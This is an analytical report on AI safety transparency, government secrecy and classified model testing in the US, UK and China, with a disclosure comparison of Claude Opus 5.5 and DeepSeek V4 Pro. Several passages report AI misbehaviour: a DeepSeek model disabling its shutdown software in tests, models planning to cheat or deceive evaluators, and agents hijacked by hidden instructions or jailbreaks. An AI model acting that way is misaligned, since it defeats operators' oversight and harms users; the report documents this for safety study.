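DeepSeek demonstrated the effect with its own models in January 2025. It trained a medium-sized model on examples from its much larger model, R1, and the smaller model then solved about 73 percent of the problems in an American school mathematics competition. A model of the same size trained by trial and error, without those examples, solved 47 percent. American companies had reason to fear that others would train models on their traces in the same way. The White House has since accused China of distilling American models on an industrial scale and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next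 Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

Hiding reasoning traces makes safety research harder. A trace sometimes shows a model planning to cheat on a task while its final answer looks honest, and an outsider who sees only a summary may miss the plan. Traces are imperfect evidence, because models can leave out what influenced them. METR could read GPT-5's traces because it had signed an NDA, but a Chinese university without such a contract could not.

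Chinese developers that release open weights disclose more of their models' reasoning. Anyone who downloads R1 can read its reasoning traces in full, because the model generates them on the user's computer. An American safety researcher can therefore study the reasoning of a leading Chinese model more closely than a Chinese researcher can study that of GPT-5, partly because OpenAI fears copying by Chinese companies.

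### Confidentiality at Chinese companies

Chinese companies that release open weights can still restrict what their employees say, because China's Labour Contract Law lets employers agree confidentiality terms with their staff. Employers that pay compensation can also bar senior managers, senior technical staff and others who know secrets from joining a competitor for up to two years. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, generally refuses to enforce such bans.

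Chinese criminal law is also stricter when the recipient is foreign. Since 2021, unlawfully supplying a trade secret to a foreign organisation or individual has been a separate offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, or more in serious cases. Prosecutors do not have to show that a foreign government would benefit, so the distinction that overturned half of Ding's convictions would not help a Chinese engineer who gave her employer's secret method to a private American company.

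Much less is public about what Chinese AI companies make their staff sign, partly because none has faced exposure on the scale of OpenAI's in 2024. In March 2025 the technology publication The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. If that is right, the company was letting anyone download its models while making it difficult for some of the people who built them to attend a workshop abroad. OpenAI, by contrast, kept GPT-5's weights private, but its staff could travel and speak within their contracts.

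Company confidentiality therefore looks broadly similar in the two countries, except that China treats disclosure to foreigners more harshly. The larger legal difference is in the state rules that still apply after an employer has agreed to a disclosure.

### The dispute over company secrecy

AI companies have some good reasons for secrecy. A precise description of a safeguard can help an attacker get around it. A company might invest less in developing an expensive safety method if competitors could freely copy it. Employees may write more candid accounts of their mistakes if they do not expect journalists to read them. An NDA can also increase disclosure, as it did when METR gained access to GPT-5's reasoning.

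The Right to Warn letter responds that companies hold much unpublished information about their models' dangers and the adequacy of their safeguards, but have strong financial incentives to avoid proper oversight. A company that decides alone what counts as confidential can hide embarrassing information as easily as trade secrets. OpenAI's exit agreements are good evidence for this complaint, because they included a lifelong ban on criticism, which protects no technical secret.

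Industry groups have also resisted legal duties to disclose. In an analysis of an earlier version of SB 53, California Assembly staff listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, while the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade bodies wanted amendments. But Anthropic endorsed the bill before it became law, so not all AI companies regarded publication as a threat.

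The companies' case for secrecy is strongest for model weights, working attack techniques and the details of safeguards still in use. It is much weaker for the fact that a company ran a particular test, for broad results, and for the cause of an incident after everyone affected has fixed the flaw. Much of what a Chinese developer would need to know to avoid repeating an American company's mistake belongs to this second group. The company could release it without a new law, provided no agency had classified it. Publishing it openly would usually satisfy the export rules as well.

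## Classified testing of AI models by governments

A company cannot release a test result that a government agency has classified, even if the company thinks it is harmless. Two American programmes have brought AI models into the classification system. Government nuclear experts have tested Anthropic's models for weapons knowledge since April 2024, and an executive order of June 2026 created a classified test of models' hacking ability. Britain tests some of the same companies' models and publishes more of its findings. China publishes the pass marks for its main compulsory test, but not each model's score.

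### Restricted Data and the nuclear tests

Most American secrets are classified because an official decided they should be, but the nuclear information known as Restricted Data is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on designing, making or using nuclear weapons, on producing material such as plutonium, and on using that material to generate energy, except what the government has removed from the category. In principle, a student who works out how to build a bomb component on her own laptop has produced Restricted Data, even if she has never seen a government document.

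Courts have hardly tested how far this rule reaches. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb by a writer who had no security clearance. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the rule can bind people who never had access to secrets.

The rule makes it hard for an AI company to test whether its own model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The tester has to ask detailed questions and know which answers are right, and a tester without clearance often can't tell. If the model answers correctly, the reply may itself be Restricted Data, stored on an ordinary company server.

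A test question can be classified too. Suppose a tester asks whether a part works better in one metal or another. The question reveals that designers face this choice, and the answer key reveals what they chose. Even if a hobbyist's website mentions both metals, readers learn something new when a government expert confirms which is correct. For the same reason, the Energy Department tells people with clearances not to comment publicly on the accuracy of such material.

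Anthropic therefore turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons. Its staff spent a year trying to draw dangerous information out of Claude, Anthropic's model, in a secure environment. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the partners were also looking for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret settings. Anthropic did not disclose in its public account of the work how much dangerous information Claude had.

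The account does describe a safeguard the partners built afterwards. NNSA listed signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff see it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels emails.

NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial examples. Anthropic generated more than 300 test prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and NNSA confirmed whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent.

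These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were weapons queries and only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless nuclear questions would still have about a 45 percent chance of flagging none of those 80. In real use, the tested classifier did raise false alarms, for instance over conversations about news from the Middle East. A second step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught dangerous prompts from Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running.

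Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with NNSA. A Chinese developer is unlikely to get NNSA's help, and Anthropic has not published the list of signs. But the developer can read how the partners worked and try the same procedure with China's nuclear experts.

### The classified hacking test

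President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for models' hacking ability and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides whether a model has reached that threshold after consulting other officials. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

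The order also directed agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI companies. A company can ask whether a model it is developing is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order explicitly rules out a compulsory licence. It gives no reason for classifying the test. It defines a covered model only by the classified threshold, so a reader cannot tell which models it covers.

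The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials refused to publish the framework even though, unlike the threshold, it is not classified. One said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Fortune (2026) reports that officials went through the document with invited companies the next day, and that the companies agreed to the arrangement. Nobody could scan or photograph the document, so the companies now rely largely on memory.

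People briefed on the meetings described some of the framework's contents for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the government's review, the model stays in high-security storage with a log of everyone who opens it. In another Axios *Scoop* (2026) a month later, a source said the definition still amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

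Little is public about how the government has used the framework. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. It is also debatable how voluntary the arrangement is. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, thinks companies have probably calculated that refusing would hurt them more than complying. This would not be surprising, since Anthropic received its export order ten days after the executive order.

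A lawsuit has revealed a little more. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reports that Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, requested the government's records on the framework and then sued. By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes them as only "very partly" revealing.

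### The dispute over secret thresholds

The order does not explain why the testing is classified, but commentators have suggested reasons. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the order but accepts that a classified test stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that a detailed public test could show attackers how to improve their own systems. Semafor's *View* argues that the real value of early access is a head start on new hacking abilities, for attack as well as defence, and that a government would naturally keep this private.

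Hickok replies that outsiders cannot find out what the threshold is, how officials chose it or whether they apply it consistently. The order does not even require an unclassified summary for Congress. This secrecy matters more than usual because the same process helps determine which organisations get the most capable models first. A threshold that nobody outside can check could favour a company with friends in the White House or disadvantage one without them.

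De Mooy proposes a compromise based on export control. For decades the government has published technical limits, such as the length of encryption keys, so that companies know when the rules apply, while keeping its own methods of assessment secret. Under her proposal, the government would do the same for AI by publishing the abilities or computing power that trigger a review.

The comparison is imperfect because anyone can look up the length of an encryption key, but a developer can only measure a model's hacking ability by running a test. A company would learn very little from the published pass mark of a secret test. Her computing-power trigger avoids this problem, but it also covers some harmless models.

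The case for secrecy is much stronger for the test's contents than for the threshold. An attacker can use a working attack technique directly, but gains almost nothing from learning that the government reviews any model that can break into half of its simulated networks unaided. A rival government would learn somewhat more from the threshold, including which abilities worry US officials, and a developer might train its model to score just below it. These are real drawbacks, but they seem less serious than having a rule that nobody outside the government can check.

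A developer can publish a good deal about a test without revealing its questions. In October 2026, for example, the American company Scale AI released DualChem, a test of 600 questions on chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses, built with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 leading models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average, and that the best scored about 67 percent. Scale has not released the questions, so a Chinese laboratory can see what DualChem measures and how models scored but cannot run the test itself.

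### The reported pause at CAISI

The executive order does not mention CAISI, though it lists the director of CAISI's parent institute among the officials to consult. Later in June, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public sees.

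Members of Congress from both parties have asked about the pause. In *CAISI Letter*, dated 26 June, Republican senator Budd (2026) asked two White House officials about the reports. His office argues that CAISI's published research helps the American companies that build models and tests (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of the House, asked the Commerce Department to justify blocking the reports and complained that CAISI was refusing to publish its findings on how Chinese models manipulate content.

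The government does not appear to have published any instruction to CAISI, so the evidence is the Journal's anonymous sources and CAISI's behaviour since, which is mostly consistent with such an instruction. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News on 8 November, says that CAISI has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The government has also renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

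The pause was partial. On 23 July, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On 16 October, CAISI joined the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency in publishing ten practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent escapes its operator's control. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that these include a definition of a near miss, which a Chinese developer could adopt at once. But the October document is guidance and contains no test results. CAISI therefore probably did receive the instruction, and by early November it had not resumed publishing its evaluations regularly.

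### What UK AISI publishes

UK AISI still publishes test results, and it now names the models. In 2024 it used colour codes to hide which companies' models it had tested. In April 2026 it released an assessment of Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos. The model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. UK AISI cautioned that the network had no active defenders, so the result did not prove that the model could break into a well-protected one.

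UK AISI has withheld much of the detail of its testing from the start. In February 2024 it said it would keep its detailed methods confidential to prevent developers from manipulating the tests, and would publish selected results without proprietary or security-sensitive information. It has published that Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack, but not enough detail to repeat every step. Inspect, its general software for running evaluations, is free for anyone to download, including in China.

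Its openness also varies by model. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 named the Chinese model and gave its overall score as 32.2 percent. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the top American models averaged 76.2 percent but that the assessment did not name them. Some of UK AISI's work reaches the public only through companies, as when Anthropic described the institute's testing of Fable 5's safeguards.

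British officials must also follow secrecy law. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, a government employee who makes a damaging disclosure about defence, security or international relations can go to prison for up to two years. UK AISI can publish more than CAISI mainly because ministers allow it to, and a later government could withdraw that permission.

### Chinese government testing

China's main compulsory test applies to public chatbots and similar services that could influence public opinion. Since August 2023, a developer has had to assess such a service and register it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before launching it.

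A February 2024 technical standard describes how developers should test their models. The developer prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks and tests the model on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. A later national standard keeps much the same approach.

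China's regulator publishes lists of registered services but not their scores. The published standard mostly covers political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing, and has no threshold for hacking or weapons knowledge. The threshold China has published is for a much less sensitive test than the one the NSA runs.

Official documents do discuss more extreme dangers. On 14 September 2026 a standards committee under the regulator published a revised AI safety framework, which warns that models might acquire resources without permission, deceive their evaluators or hide what they can do, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). The framework does not report how any particular model behaved.

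In Paris in February 2025, China presented the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as its counterpart to the American and British institutes. CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Lab and BAAI, rather than a government laboratory with its own testers. Scott Singer and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, concluded in 2025 that its main job was to represent China in international discussions, not to test models.

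Individual members of the network run tests, such as the Shanghai AI Lab's study of self-copying, so a Western institute that wants results is likely to do better working with a member than with the network itself. Before sharing unpublished material, an American institute must check which member will receive it, because one member, BAAI, is on the Entity List.

Chinese AI companies also publish few safety results. Arab48 relays a Reuters report on a study by SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, which looked for safety results for 857 models that nine large Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found them for 31 models, or 3.6 percent, and only nine of those had results available by launch. The method makes the share look low because SemiAnalysis counted each version and size of a model separately and did not credit smaller versions with the main model's results.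 SemiAnalysis also warned that a missing result does not prove that nobody ran a test.

Independent groups in China can publish unwelcome findings. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua, reported that when a new DeepSeek model was warned of an imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. The figure fell to 2 percent when the instructions told the model to allow the shutdown. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) calls this an unusual public assessment of a Chinese model by a Chinese group. Fangcun used DeepSeek's public service and took no money or special access from the company, so it did not have to ask DeepSeek or a ministry for the data.

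China may also run secret tests of what AI models know about hacking or weapons. Under the State Secrets Law, the head of the responsible institution can approve classifying these tests, and foreigners might never learn of them. The United States, by contrast, has announced that it runs classified tests.

### What each government could still share

A CAISI scientist at the Singapore workshop could tell Chinese colleagues that the NSA's hacking test exists, because the executive order is public, but she could not describe how the test works. A Chinese official could explain the registration test in some detail, including its pass marks, but would need approval to reveal a model's score if the regulator treats it as a state secret or work secret.

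| What a participant might share | American nuclear tests | NSA hacking test | UK AISI tests | Chinese registration test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That the test exists | Public | Public | Usually public | Public |
| Its structure | Public in outline | Classified | Public in outline | Public |
| The threshold | Not public | Classified | No general pass mark | Public |
| A model's score | Not public, except for the classifier's accuracy | Goes to developers "as appropriate" | Often public | Not public |
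| The test questions | Partly classified | Classified | Mostly withheld | Developers write their own and rarely publish them |

In the United States, who can release information depends on the kind of secret. Executive Order 13526, which has governed ordinary classification since 2009, allows the official who classified something, or that official's successor or supervisor, to declassify it. The NSA's threshold should fall under this rule. The order also forbids officials to classify information merely to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment, and it lets outsiders request a review.

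Restricted Data is harder to release. The Energy Department decides whether to release it, jointly with the Defense Department if the information mainly concerns the military use of weapons. Neither Anthropic nor an individual NNSA tester can waive this rule. Anyone who passes on Restricted Data with reason to believe that it will give a foreign country an advantage faces up to ten years in prison, or up to life if they intend that result.

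A government can also share a secret with another government without declassifying it. The United States has exchanged nuclear weapons information with Britain under a special agreement since 1958, but has no such agreement with China. The secrecy around the new hacking test excludes some allies as well as China. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that allied governments outside the process must guess how it works.

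Much of what a dialogue needs does not require declassification. The American and British bodies belong to a network of government testers from nine countries and the European Union. China is not a member. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* sets out the network's recommended practices for automated tests, which Chinese testers can use without joining.

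Governments could go further by following the example of NNSA's list of warning signs. Its experts wrote the list as a new document, without declassifying their knowledge of weapons. Anthropic's staff were allowed to read it, and it was detailed enough to build a safeguard. The NSA could similarly write an unclassified description of the kinds of attack it tests for, leaving out the working techniques and the exact threshold. In return, Chinese regulators could share the most common reasons models fail registration, without naming the companies. Each document would need approval from the office that holds the information, but neither would require a change in the law.

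## What outsiders can learn about one American and one Chinese model

Anthropic publishes far more about the dangers of Claude Opus 5.5 than DeepSeek does about those of DeepSeek V4 Pro, but DeepSeek publishes far more about how its model works. On a simple count of eight kinds of information, the two companies tie. In two broader indexes, the leading American companies also disclose more about risk, but the indexes do not show that Chinese companies are generally more open about everything else.

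### The two models compared

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 with its *System Card* (2026). DeepSeek released a preview of V4 Pro in April 2026, and NVIDIA (2026) dates the official version to 13 August. DeepSeek described the preview in a technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and a short model card (DeepSeek, 2026). According to DeepSeek's own description, which the hosting company FriendliAI copied in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, the official version keeps the preview's structure but is much better at agent tasks. The preview's documents should therefore still be right about the architecture, but they may not cover all of the later training.

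In the table below, "public" means a published document answers the main question an outsider would ask. "Partly public" means the document gives only an outline or leaves out something important.

Anthropic's system card gives the most information about risk. The company treats Opus 5.5 as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons, but not to help invent new ones. It reports that the model is still far from replacing its research staff, and that the model matches or beats its predecessors on every hacking test in the card. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards used in its products, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

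Anthropic describes its safeguards but does not publish the programs that enforce them. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that the company redirects most cybersecurity tasks to an older model and screens a coding agent's actions before the agent carries them out.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two outside testers, Frontier Design and METR. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and tested only whether it could greatly speed up AI research. METR drafted its summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. These terms seem looser than OpenAI's. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the report needed OpenAI's approval, as it had with GPT-5.

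The best source on incidents is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two related models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. After disclosing incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer did not intend) from very low to low.

Anthropic has not published the size, architecture or training compute of earlier Claude models, and has described their training only in outline. Three marks in the table are based on the assumption that it followed the same practice with Opus 5.5.

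DeepSeek's technical report is much more informative on these subjects. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, then trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, and finally trained a single model to imitate them all. In the report, DeepSeek even estimates that it trails the best models by three to six months in reasoning, the sort of information about a country's progress that governments often prefer to keep quiet.

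An outsider can also estimate the computing power DeepSeek used. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 operations

This leaves out the later specialist training, so the true total is somewhat higher, but still only about a tenth of the 10^26 operations at which California's SB 53 begins to apply.

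The report's table of contents has no section on dangerous-capability tests or safeguards. The model card describes V4 as suitable for "everyday use" and contains no information on tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing or incidents. It gives more detail about data, but names only two broad sources for the main training run: public internet material and data licensed from other companies.

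| Information | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Not public: Help Net Security lists access only through Anthropic and cloud companies | Public, in DeepSeek's online repository |
| Architecture | Probably not public, going by earlier Claude models | Public, in *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Training method | Probably partly public, going by earlier Claude models | Partly public, in *DeepSeek-V4* |
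| Training compute | Probably not public, going by earlier Claude models | Partly public: *DeepSeek-V4* gives the figures for an estimate |
| Dangerous-capability results | Public, in Anthropic's system card | Not public: none in DeepSeek's model card |
| Safeguards | Partly public, in Anthropic's system card | Not public: none in DeepSeek's model card |
| Outside tests | Partly public, in METR's summary | Not public: none in DeepSeek's model card |
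| Incidents | Partly public, in Anthropic's card for related models | Not public: none in DeepSeek's model card |

Opus 5.5 has one item marked "public", four "partly public" and three "not public". V4 Pro has two "public", two "partly public" and four "not public". With two points for "public" and one for "partly public", each model scores 6 out of 16.

The tie depends on which rows are included, and a more generous marker could count DeepSeek's training method as public, which would put DeepSeek one point ahead. The difference by subject is much more robust. DeepSeek scores 6 and Anthropic 1 in the four rows about the model itself. In the four rows about risk, Anthropic scores 5 and DeepSeek 0.

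Outsiders can partly fill DeepSeek's empty rows by downloading the weights and testing them, though this would not reveal any incidents inside the company. They cannot work out Opus 5.5's architecture from its system card.

### Whether the pair is typical

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a Stanford-led project, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power and the use of their models. Its team contacted 23 companies, scored 13 and gave them a chance to clarify their practices. The index included Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek, for the first time. The average score fell from 58 in the previous edition to 40, though stricter questions may explain part of the fall.

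Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26. The nine American companies averaged 43 and the two Chinese ones 29. But the American scores ranged from 14 for xAI and the image company Midjourney to 95 for IBM. Without IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, the American average drops to about 31, two points above the Chinese one.

A company's transparency score seems to depend heavily on its willingness to help the researchers. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* covers six companies that did not submit a report, including Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. For these, the team compiled the evidence itself and used an AI agent to look for anything it had missed. The six averaged 25, against 54 for the seven that submitted reports. Among the six, DeepSeek and Alibaba came second and third, behind Anthropic. The gap may arise because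 more open companies are readier to submit a report, but the team may also have missed some of what the other six had published.

The index is also a little old for judging Opus 5.5 and V4 Pro. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* scored earlier models, including Claude 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, is more recent and covers safety practice as well as disclosure. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators for nine companies, and seven experts graded the companies in six areas.

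On its scale, where a straight A is worth 4.0, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32 and xAI 0.65. The Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek scored 0.88, 0.87 and 0.47. The American average is about 1.8 and the Chinese average about 0.7. That difference is large, but the gap between Anthropic and xAI is nearly twice as large. Two of the three Chinese companies scored higher than xAI, and the French company Mistral came last.

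The institute admits it often cannot distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that says little about its practices. It also cannot check most of what companies claim. Five companies answered its survey, including Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu. Z.ai is on the US Entity List, but this does not prevent it from answering Americans' questions. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not reply, so the graders had less evidence about them.

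Some of the indicators also suit Western companies better. In the information-sharing area, companies earn credit for reporting to a G7 scheme, signing an EU code of practice and answering the institute's own survey. China is not in the G7. None of the ten indicators in that area directly rewards publishing weights or an architecture. An indicator in another area measures whether a company stops users from removing safeguards by further training, which a company that gives away its weights can hardly do.

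The institute took some steps against national bias. It gave the seven graders a summary of Chinese regulation, and one of them, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing. The summary may even have raised some Chinese grades, since the institute says that the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety.

Both indexes could still miss documents that exist only in Chinese. An English search might overlook Alibaba's joint report with a Chinese standards institute on red teaming, for example. Language explains little of what is missing about V4 Pro, however, because the Chinese version of DeepSeek's model card gives the same information about architecture, size and licence.

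### Where the expected pattern fails

Opus 5.5 and V4 Pro almost perfectly fit the pattern many people would expect, with American companies revealing more about risks and Chinese companies revealing more about the model itself. The indexes support only part of this pattern.

The claim about risks holds for the leading American companies, whose advantage is mainly in reporting extreme risks. In the Future of Life Institute's grades for risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-, while all three Chinese companies failed. On harms that models already cause, measured partly by standard safety tests, Z.ai and Alibaba each received a C-, ahead of Meta and xAI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers of leading models rarely report results on tests of responsible AI, which includes fairness and privacy.

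The claim that Chinese companies are more open about the model itself is weaker, because it is true mostly of what a user needs to run the model. Chinese companies publish more weights, and a company that publishes weights usually has to reveal the architecture so that others can run them. But DeepSeek and Alibaba scored below Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the transparency index, which covers how companies build and distribute their models. The total scores combine many subjects, so DeepSeek may still lead on architecture. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* concludes that openness about weights does not guarantee transparency in general. It also lists Alibaba, DeepSeek and Anthropic among ten companies that disclosed none of the key information about their environmental impact.

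### Who can test whom

In September 2025 CAISI reported on three DeepSeek models: R1, an updated R1 and V3.1. It ran downloaded copies, so it did not need DeepSeek's consent. It compared them on 19 sets of tests with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every test. CAISI also tried to hijack AI agents by hiding malicious instructions in the material they were working on. Agents built on the updated R1 were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on leading American models. In simulation, some sent phishing emails or stole login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, the updated R1 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as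 many false or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

In a paper on R1 published in *Nature* two weeks before CAISI's report, DeepSeek described the model's own safety as moderate, comparable to that of OpenAI's older GPT-4o, and said that adding the company's separate risk control system made the model much safer. CAISI tested downloaded copies, which did not include that system. So the 94 percent figure may overstate the danger to people who use DeepSeek's own service, but it is relevant to a business that downloads the model and runs it without a filter.

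In *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025), Eric Hartford, an American developer of open models, argued that CAISI's report presented ordinary weaknesses as a security threat, although CAISI had found no backdoor and no code that secretly sent data to China. The results are still useful, because a model can be easy to hijack even if nobody planted a backdoor. Hartford's criticism of the presentation is stronger. Howard Lutnick, whose department promotes American AI and oversees CAISI, announced the report as proof that American AI was dominant and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

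The test of government narratives is also the least useful part for a safety dialogue, because an American agency decided which answers counted as misleading and a Chinese official is unlikely to accept its judgement. The hijacking test avoids this problem. The model's weights are public, so a laboratory in Beijing could run a similar attack on the same model and compare the results.

CAISI has kept testing Chinese models despite the reported pause in its publications, including Kimi K3, which it jointly assessed in July 2026. A Chinese institute cannot openly test Opus 5.5. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to organisations controlled from China or another unsupported country, wherever they operate. This includes any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a country. OpenAI began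 blocking access to its developer service from China in July 2024, and Google does not offer its equivalent service in mainland China.

Anthropic's rule depends on who controls an organisation and where it operates, not on a user's nationality. At the workshop in Singapore, the researcher from Shanghai could not use her laboratory's account to test Opus 5.5, even though Anthropic serves customers in Singapore. A Chinese citizen employed by a Singaporean university could test the model. Under the American export order of June 2026, both would have needed a licence to use Fable 5.

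The bans evidently do not stop all testing. According to DeepSeek's technical report, V4 Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Opus 4.5 in an internal evaluation, so someone at DeepSeek apparently had results from Anthropic's models. A safety institute would find it harder to rely on unauthorised access, because Anthropic could close the institute's account halfway through a study, and admitting how it got the results could embarrass the institute.

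Chinese testers can also study open-weight American models, such as gpt-oss, but these are usually less capable than their developers' best models. Testers would learn little from them about Opus 5.5, whose test results matter more to someone worried about extreme risks.

Protection against copying can hinder American and European testers too. On Opus 5.5, newer accounts on Anthropic's developer service cannot alter earlier parts of a conversation. Anthropic says this restriction makes large-scale copying harder. Safety researchers sometimes make such changes, for example to see whether a model corrects a false statement they have attributed to it. Those with newer accounts would presumably need Anthropic's help to run this test on Opus 5.5.

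### How much comes from law and how much from company choice

Company choice explains almost everything in the four rows about the model itself. No American law stopped Anthropic from publishing Opus 5.5's architecture, and openly published weights generally fall outside American export control. Anthropic keeps its own weights private to protect its business and to stop people removing the safeguards. DeepSeek gives its weights away although no Chinese law requires it to, perhaps because free models win users abroad.

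European law may have influenced what DeepSeek wrote about V4. The model card's headings closely follow a form in the EU's code of practice for general AI models. The form also has fields for training compute and energy use, which are meant only for regulators, and DeepSeek's public card includes neither. If DeepSeek did use the form, it published roughly the parts meant for companies that build on its model.

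The computing estimate also matters in Europe, where the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must test it for serious risks and report serious incidents to the authorities, though it need not publish everything it finds. V4 Pro's main training run comes to about 97 percent of that amount, and later training might bring the total above the threshold. The estimate is too rough to settle whether it does, but it gives European regulators good reason to ask DeepSeek for the exact figure.

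Law has more influence on what the companies disclose in the four rows about risk. SB 53 requires Anthropic to publish some of this information, while Chinese secrecy and counter-espionage law could make DeepSeek's lawyers nervous about publishing a strong hacking result. But law doesn't fully explain what either company publishes. Anthropic was publishing dangerous-capability results before SB 53 existed, and DeepSeek published safety test results for R1 in *Nature* while China's current secrecy law was in force.

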